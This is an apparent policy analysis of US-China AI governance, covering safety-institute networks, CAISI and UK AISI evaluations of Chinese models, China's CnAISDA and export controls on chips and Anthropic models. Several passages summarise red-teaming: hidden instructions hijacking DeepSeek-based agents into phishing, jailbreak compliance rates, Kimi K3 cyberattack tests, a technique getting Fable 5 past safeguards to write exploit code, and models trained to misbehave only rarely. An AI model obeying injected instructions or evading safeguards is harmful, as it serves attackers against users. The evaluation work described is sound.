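
### What dual-use agreements found

AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examined five international arrangements for other dual-use technologies, covering nuclear energy, nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons, biological weapons and exports of sensitive goods. It concluded that an AI agreement would probably need effective verification.

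Their main cautionary example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections and did not detect the Soviet Union's cheating. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, partly because inspectors might have learned the secrets of American companies. Any AI agreement would face the same objection, since private companies own most of the leading American models.

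But the cases also suggest that inspectors are better at settling accusations than at discovering cheating. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency could then send inspectors to Iran and confirm that it had broken its obligations, but no agency had the right to inspect the Soviet programme.

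Even good verification depends on politics. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces for years. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, blaming Western support for Ukraine. The last of the treaties expired in February 2026.

A rival with a veto could also make a shared AI protocol useless without violating it, by blocking the frequent updates the protocol would need. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, decides by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists.

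Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found several common objections to the comparison: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do much of the research, and software is harder to detect than a missile. Hatz replies that such differences can be useful because they show which nuclear policies would not work for AI. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear cases. But the differences also mean that a successful arms inspection provides only limited reassurance, since missiles are easier to count than AI models, which a developer can copy to another computer in minutes.

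### What scientists from both countries have agreed

Prominent scientists have been discussing these subjects outside government since October 2023, when Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the United States started the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The group has met five times, most recently in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

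The statements have covered much of the same ground:

- In Beijing in March 2024, participants called for "red lines" that AI development should not cross (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024)). These included systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction.
- In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and support independent research on verification, as summarized in AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024).
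- In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for AI systems to remain under human control (Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*).
- The London declaration of 2026 addressed the possible loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

The Singapore Consensus has brought in more companies and officials. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first version in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. The 2026 version followed a meeting in May and had contributors from 13 countries. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, all acting in a personal capacity.

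The 2026 text calls for shared reporting of serious incidents, agreed risk thresholds, and tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

Casper and Mindermann also list some risk evaluations among the areas of "mutual interest", although Bucknall and colleagues had judged evaluations to be one of the harder areas. The two positions are compatible if Casper and Mindermann mean tests of less sensitive abilities. Their text cites the 2025 study by Bucknall and colleagues in support, and Mindermann and Bengio worked on both, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

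By the 2025 study's definitions, these statements are mostly coordination, in which people accept a common goal and pursue it separately, rather than collaboration, in which they do the work together. Some exchanges have come closer to collaboration. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has adapted intelligence agencies' methods for spotting a coming crisis so that they can give early warning of a loss of control over AI. Western experts presented the approach in Shanghai and Beijing, according to IST's *Ahead of Beijing*. Methods from national security can evidently be general enough to explain to a rival.

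The Beijing statement compared such efforts to the scientific and government contacts that helped prevent nuclear war (Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*). Adler's account of missile defence suggests such contacts can influence governments when scientists have access to officials. The AI scientists have some access in China. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, discussed safety privately with Chinese officials in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Two researchers from a think tank under China's industry ministry contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, but its list of contributors includes nobody from a US government agency.

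## AI safety institutes without China, and the bodies China is building

Scientists from both countries can recommend shared tests and incident reports, but governments have to carry them out. In November 2024 ten governments launched a network of AI safety institutes that could have done some of this work jointly. China was not one of them, although a year earlier it had signed a declaration promising to support such a network.

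### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The former prime minister Liz Truss asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. Sunak argued that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice minister of science and technology with a delegation of academics.

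DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project, reports that China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which promised support for an "internationally inclusive" research network on frontier AI safety. Chinese representatives also attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, where the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments, but China did not join the governments that agreed there to build a network of AI safety institutes.

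The network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting as individuals.

DigiChina reports three guesses that observers made privately about why China was absent. Chinese officials may have been slow to set up an institute, the organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Beijing may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina concludes that the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason.

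Later events suggest that this was only a small part of the reason for China's absence. China presented its own counterpart to the AI safety institutes in February 2025, but the network still had the same ten members in December. It is unclear whether China ever asked to join.

### The argument over letting China in

Just before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) weighed the arguments for and against Chinese membership. No country is immune to AI-enabled cyberattacks or weapons, so members would benefit if a country near the frontier followed the same safety practices. But American officials had raised concerns that China would misuse AI. Members might also hesitate to give a rival anything that could help it build more powerful systems, such as details of a model's design or techniques for getting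 the best performance out of it.

They suggested a middle course, in which China could become an associate member without a vote, or particular Chinese universities and laboratories could take part as observers. Short projects would limit the damage if the cooperation went badly. The Bletchley summit had worked somewhat like this, since Britain invited Chinese officials to some meetings and not to others. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, had hinted that she might invite Chinese scientists to San Francisco.

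The compromise looks reasonable because the objection applied to little of what the network was likely to share. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing access to unreleased models even among the ten members. They expected Britain and the United States to keep their own arrangements with AI companies. That left material they considered very low-risk, such as testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons from setting up an institute.

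The network also had no secretariat and no written procedure for admitting members or making decisions, so the organizers could leave China off the list without anyone having to veto its membership or explain a refusal.

### What the members tested together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) mentioned joint tests only as a possibility in its mission statement, but its members had already tried one. American, British and Singaporean testers led a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. They examined its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented facts when it should have answered from a supplied text.

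Singapore led a larger exercise in 2025. Testers gave more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The prompts were in ten languages, including English, Telugu and Kiswahili, and covered five areas, such as violent crime and privacy. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and AI graders sometimes disagreed with human reviewers.

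A third exercise that year tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The testers cared less about the scores than about learning how to run such tests.

One of the ten languages in the second exercise was Mandarin. Chinese testers could have helped with the translations, and they would have learned few secrets because the models were public. Even the cyber tests in the third exercise came from public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Revised realism cannot explain why China was absent from work that involved so little dangerous material. The power explanation fits better if Washington did not want the Chinese government as a member, whatever was on the agenda. Washington probably did hold that view, but nobody has documented it.

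### From "safety" to "security" and "measurement"

In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. The institute was already doing some of this work. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested models in areas "critical to national security and public safety" since November 2023.

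The United States went further that June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He gave it the job of assessing rivals' AI systems and resisting foreign regulation that might burden American companies.

The network was the last to change its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science when its members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference. Britain took over as coordinator, according to CADE Project's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The British and American institutes had previously shared most of the organizing. The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems.

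The British and American institutes adopted the language of security and national advantage, while the network chose a highly technical name. "Measurement" was probably also acceptable to the Trump administration, which would have helped keep the United States in the network.

The membership did not change with the new name. If technical language were enough to bring in a rival, the name should have made it easier to invite China, so this is evidence against the framing explanation. The evidence is weak because the two most important members were talking more about security at the same time.

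### How the United States tests Chinese models

CAISI doesn't need China's permission to test most Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The American audit inspectors had to wait more than a decade for Chinese files, but CAISI could begin testing DeepSeek's models as soon as it received instructions in President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

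CAISI published its first results that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from the standards agency that houses CAISI, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The security results were more striking:

- Testers hid malicious instructions in material that an agent would read while doing a task for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey them than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
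- Testers also used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

These are ordinary safety findings, and DeepSeek's engineers could use them to fix the model. But CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Lutnick presented the whole evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese official reading this would have had trouble separating the technical findings from the promotion of American AI.

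### Measuring the gap

The 2026 evaluation of a newer DeepSeek model had a drier tone and a better method. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. To combine results from different tests, it borrowed a technique that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

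p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. CAISI then puts capability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model roughly equal to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The model was level with American models only two months old, according to DeepSeek's own figures.

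Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

| Test | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| Translating programs into another programming language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | No | 46% | 79% |

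The gap is much wider on the two tests whose tasks could not have been in DeepSeek's training data. One possible reason is that the data did include the public questions, or close copies of them. Another is that both models score near the top of the science test, which leaves little room for a gap.

CAISI took some sensible precautions. It chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science test to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, a finding unfavourable to American companies. In 2025 it had found an American model cheaper.

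But CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps the tasks secret, so DeepSeek cannot check the result most damaging to it. The Basel Committee's reviewers questioned Chinese regulators in Beijing and let them correct problems before the final grade. By contrast, CAISI published its findings as an outsider, without relying on answers from China.

### Can a Chinese model carry out a cyberattack?

In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested how much Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would help an attacker. They did this days before the company planned to release the model's weights.

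UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In the first, models had to turn 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was running code of its choosing on the target. The best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test used a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

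With one success in ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the average number of steps is the more reliable comparison. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off an alarm. Even so, the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had a way in, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

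Anyone could read these results, including people choosing a model for an attack. The institutes evidently thought warning defenders was worth that risk. Moonshot and the Chinese government could also read the results, so China received the conclusions of Western safety testing without taking part in it.

American politicians have drawn harsher conclusions from the spread of Chinese models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared them to telecoms equipment from Huawei. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked, until Congress had to pay billions to remove it. The committee also warned that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is partly true, because a developer could train a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances. But if officials apply the argument only to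 Chinese models, no test result can reassure them, and a joint testing programme would have little political value in Washington.

### China's counterpart: CnAISDA

China presented its own institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. It is a coalition of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety".

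The association's main job is to represent China abroad, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025). It doesn't test frontier models itself and has no power over Chinese developers. Its leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible, but they could not establish exactly how the association and the government are related. Tsinghua supplies the association's address and telephone number.

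The people involved are well connected. They include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, and Andrew Yao, who helped start the scientists' dialogues on AI safety. Several had worried about catastrophic risks for years. Singer and colleagues think that the government backed them mainly to gain a part in international discussions, and that economic growth remains its priority.

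Such a body's structure and lack of legal power need not prevent it from working as a peer of the British and American institutes. Canada and France also built their institutes partly from existing research groups. Adan and colleagues point out that, among the network's members, only the European Union's AI Office has significant authority to regulate.

The lack of testers is a bigger problem, but three of the association's members do test models. Some of their tests resemble Western ones, such as checking whether a model gives advice on making dangerous chemicals. Others look for answers that would harm China's national image, which is similar to CAISI's count of Communist Party narratives. Singer and colleagues say the quality of the Chinese tests is sometimes unclear.

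CnAISDA could probably have supplied competent people for a joint exercise like the one on languages, but it would be a weaker partner for anything that needed a promise from the Chinese government, such as reporting serious incidents within a day. A Basel Committee representative has to be senior enough to commit their institution, and it isn't clear which institutions, if any, CnAISDA's experts could commit.

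Safety testing in China also goes on outside the association. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports tests of a model that CAISI had examined in a different version. DeepSeek paid for the work, but the payment did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek had no right to change those results. Testers in the two countries have examined closely related versions of the same public model within a few months of each other. They could compare methods without either side revealing a secret, but they have no official channel for doing so.

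### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters.

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. Russia is a full member, although it had lost access to central bankers' meetings in Basel four years earlier. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony.

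The organization differs from the network of institutes in almost every respect. It is based on a treaty signed by China's foreign minister rather than the head of a laboratory. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions no tests, standards or inspections.

Specialists who discussed the organization a week later were mostly unimpressed, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). They noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and described it as closer to a public relations exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also thought China had done more for poorer countries by releasing free models than through diplomacy.

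That may underrate the appeal. Before the UN's first dialogue on AI, the organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. An organization that promises to help countries develop AI offers what many governments say they want. The network of institutes mostly offers help with measuring risks, which matters less to a country with no advanced models to test.

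Some Chinese institutions also want to take part in the measurement work. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a member of CnAISDA, launched an initiative in Geneva inviting organizations everywhere to pool their tests and testing capacity. If it attracts partners, there could be two sets of AI tests and no agreed way to compare them.

### The UN, and what the United States will accept

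The United Nations is the only place where both governments discuss AI with all other countries. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all regions. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, lead it. The panel presented its first report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 member states.

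The panel made no policy recommendations because its leaders thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. This fairly pure form of depoliticization probably helps both governments tolerate the panel, but it also means the panel cannot propose the rules on which the governments disagree. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 percent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 percent. This concentration helps explain why a forum of 193 states can do so little. Snidal argued that relative gains matter less as the number of competitors grows, but including the other 191 countries in a forum doesn't make them competitors in AI.

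In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. The following July, a senior adviser from Kratsios's office spoke for the United States in Geneva about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

Washington has also kept its domestic approach voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release, and explicitly rules out a licensing system. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge. CAISI's parent agency has only a consultative role, although CAISI has testing agreements with five leading American developers. Foreign testers who want to talk to the Americans may increasingly find that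 the security agencies make the important decisions.

The United States does make international agreements on AI when it can choose the partners and the subject. In June 2026, 34 other countries joined it in a statement favouring AI-led growth. It also leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories working on chip and mineral supplies. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and China's new organization in July, so smaller countries do not necessarily feel they have to pick a side.

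Chinese commentators see American proposals as a way to lock in an advantage. One of them, Chen Xia, argued that the United States wanted global rules that would keep other countries permanently behind, while China wanted a fairer say (quoted in Asia Times, 2026). This account is partisan, but both it and the American one reflect the assumption that whoever writes the rules will write them for their own benefit.

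### The Paris Call

France tried to bring the main players together on 9 November 2026 at a meeting in the presidential palace in Paris. About 50 people took part, many by video, and some signed a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China signed it, although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, joined the discussion.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries as signatories, but the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, while Google and Meta did not.

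The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and said the renamed network of institutes could help make results comparable. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and put them in a public repository. They also want faster warnings about serious incidents, but they promised only to explore whether a formal warning system would help.

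The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and it does not set shared limits on risk. Bank supervisors also began without binding rules, but the countries with the biggest banks soon agreed on a numerical standard, which gave supervisors something specific to debate. The Paris signatories have no such standard, and the countries with about 90 percent of the computing power did not sign. Several leading American companies did, so the declaration reaches further than the list of countries suggests.

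China can use much of what the signatories publish, just as Russia can still read the Basel standards. Britain hopes to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). China and the United States both belong to the G20, so neither would have to apply to join.

### Why China joined one club and not the other

When China joined the Basel Committee in 2009, the committee already had standards that Chinese banks could use to improve their reputation abroad. A Chinese AI company has no comparable reason to want a seat in the network of institutes, because the network has no standard to meet and gives no grades. Membership would also be unlikely to reassure members of Congress who compare Chinese models to Huawei's equipment.

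Another difference is that the rich countries needed China's help in 2009, while the ten governments in San Francisco did not think they needed it for anything urgent. They could test Chinese models without asking permission, and their joint exercises worked well enough without Chinese testers.

China now has an organization with 28 other members, and its government will be harder to bring into a Western-led network now that it has a competing institution to promote. The rich countries avoided this problem in 2009 by enlarging their own financial committees instead of keeping China out. But exclusion probably wasn't the main reason China founded the organization. It had declared its ambition to shape global AI rules as early as 2017, and it might have founded the organization anyway.

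The arrangement also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models' weights. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized saw signs that commercial pressure was making those companies less open. When British and American testers examined Kimi K3, its weights were not yet public, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few cyber tests. If the best Chinese models stay private, Western institutes will need someone in China to give them access, as American audit inspectors did before 2022.

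## Export controls on AI, and the Financial Stability Board's response

American companies let customers use their best models over the internet but keep the weights secret, so the US government can cut those customers off. It did this on 12 June 2026, when it barred all foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic. Two days earlier, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), where Chinese officials sit alongside American ones, had published a draft of the advice the US had requested on how banks should use AI.

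### Chips and rare earths

The US government first controlled AI through hardware. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to send China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rule also covered many chips made outside the United States with American technology.

The department scored chips to separate the ones that concerned it from ordinary ones. It multiplied the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992.

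The limit was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia cut that speed to 400 and kept selling to China with the slower chip, the A800. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test and added a lower tier, which began at 2,400 for chips of this kind. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below that tier.

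In January 2025 the Biden administration capped chip exports to much of the world and restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May, saying it had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. The Trump administration had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but in August it agreed to let them resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20, if the government got 25 percent. Taking a share of the revenue is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese access to these chips threatens American survival.

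Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. A rule aimed at this practice has been in force since 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

China has replied mainly by restricting materials that American industry needs.

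| When | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Restricted memory chips used in AI and listed 140 more organizations | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raised tariffs sharply | Required licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made from them |
| September and October 2025 | Extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Added five rare earths and claimed control over foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese material |
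| November 2025 | Suspended the ownership rule for a year | Suspended the October measures for a year |

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. Within weeks of China's April 2025 export controls, carmakers in several countries had stopped some production because they could not get magnets. In the November truce, Washington suspended a security measure that was only six weeks old, which suggests that the pressure worked. But China had imposed its April controls in response to tariffs, so the dispute was not only about AI.

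### Are chips a chokepoint?

Advanced chips meet both of Farrell and Newman's conditions for weaponized interdependence: others depend on a hub, and a state can control it. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them, and one Dutch company sells the machines that print their finest patterns. All three depend on American technology or customers, and the Commerce Department has decades of experience with export licences.

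But a chip keeps working after the supplier cuts off its owner. A bank needs dollar clearing for every dollar payment, while an AI company that has bought 10,000 chips can use them for years. The company can also stockpile chips before a rule takes effect, or buy them from smugglers afterwards. Nvidia doesn't learn what its customers compute, so selling chips gives the United States nothing like the payment records it got from SWIFT.

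American chips are also easier to replace than the dollar. A bank that stops using the dollar has to find other banks willing to do the same, but a Chinese developer can switch to Huawei's chips on its own if it rewrites software and accepts slower hardware. Each new American restriction gives it another reason to switch.

Export controls seem to have slowed China's AI development without stopping it. China has much less computing power for AI than the United States, but American testers put DeepSeek's best model only months behind American models. The controls probably explain some of the gap in computing power, although American companies have also spent far more. Restrictions on rare earth exports have the same weakness, since buyers can stockpile rare earths and open new mines, but building refineries takes years.

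Access to a model on its developer's servers is a much better chokepoint than a chip, because the user needs the servers for every answer and the developer can cut off access at any moment. The developer may also keep records of what users ask. Anthropic, for example, retained Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to catch people trying to get around its safeguards. The main limit on this power is that customers can switch to another model, including Chinese ones they can download.

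### From Mythos to the order of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. When Anthropic's testers told it to write working attacks, it reportedly succeeded on the first attempt in more than 83 percent of cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which let roughly 40 to 50 organizations use Mythos to find and repair flaws before attackers found them. The Next Web names Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and JPMorgan as partners, all of them American. Large Japanese banks got access in May. Unsurprisingly, no Chinese institution is known to have joined, since Anthropic had stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in September 2025.

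On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found requests that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

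The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

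The order made no distinction between rivals and allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, yet the order excluded its staff just as it excluded Chinese military intelligence. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

Anthropic disputed the danger. It later reported that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the government was withholding from foreigners a capability that a Chinese company already offered. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

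It is also unclear why the government singled out Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* reports speculation that the order was connected to an earlier fight, in which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. Earlier in June, the administration boasted of removing constraints on AI developers, and its executive order of 2 June kept government testing of new models voluntary.

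### When does using a model count as exporting it?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Commerce had often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, and public rules often followed. This letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

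Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation against supplying military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about those services. But it knows of no precedent for using concern about a few countries to justify requiring a licence for every foreign person.

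The harder legal question was whether anything had been exported. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even on American soil, as engineers on standards committees with Huawei had learned. But the rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's essay argues that a Fable user receives neither. The user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The Commerce Department itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export.

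The department's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models. So someone with access to a model can, with enough effort, recover some of what its weights contain.

The essay answers this by comparing the case to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. An expert can slowly work back from object code to something like the source, but the rules still don't treat giving a foreigner object code as a release. This is a good argument about the existing text, but it has little bearing on whether Congress should give the department this power. A bill to give the department authority over remote access was pending in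 June. The November 2026 rule was legally safer because it attached the licence to the chips in the data centre, not to what customers do with them.

The order was an unusual case of securitization because the exceptional measure, a confidential letter that took effect at once, came before any public claim about survival. The department didn't have to persuade Congress or the public because it could rely on powers Congress had already given it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded those powers.

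### What still applied to Mythos 5

The department began to loosen the order on 26 June, with a second letter that allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards and was less dangerous, so nobody could use that model for another four days.

The controls ended on 30 June, but accounts differ on whether they ended for both models. The disagreement may come from a post by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, which mentions only the approval of Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the same day the controls ended, states that the government had lifted them for both models.

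Mythos 5, however, stayed restricted. Anthropic had restored access only for a set of American organizations and was still coordinating with the government before restoring it for other partners at home and abroad. Most likely, the legal order had ended for both models after 18 days, but an informal arrangement continued for Mythos 5. That arrangement gave the US government a say over foreign access without a licence requirement that anyone could challenge in court.

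Another developer accepted an arrangement like Anthropic's. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June the company released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were.

To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging ways around a model's safeguards. Its criteria are how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same.

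Such a scale might have given the government and the company something specific to argue about in June. It is also quite separable, because an official can explain all four criteria to a foreign counterpart without describing any technique. So far it is a proposal by American companies, which would be grading their own products.

### The FSB takes up Mythos

Financial officials reacted to Mythos within days. Andrew Bailey, who runs the Bank of England and chairs the FSB, said in April that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". Banks use a lot of old software, much of it from the same few suppliers, so one flaw can expose many banks.

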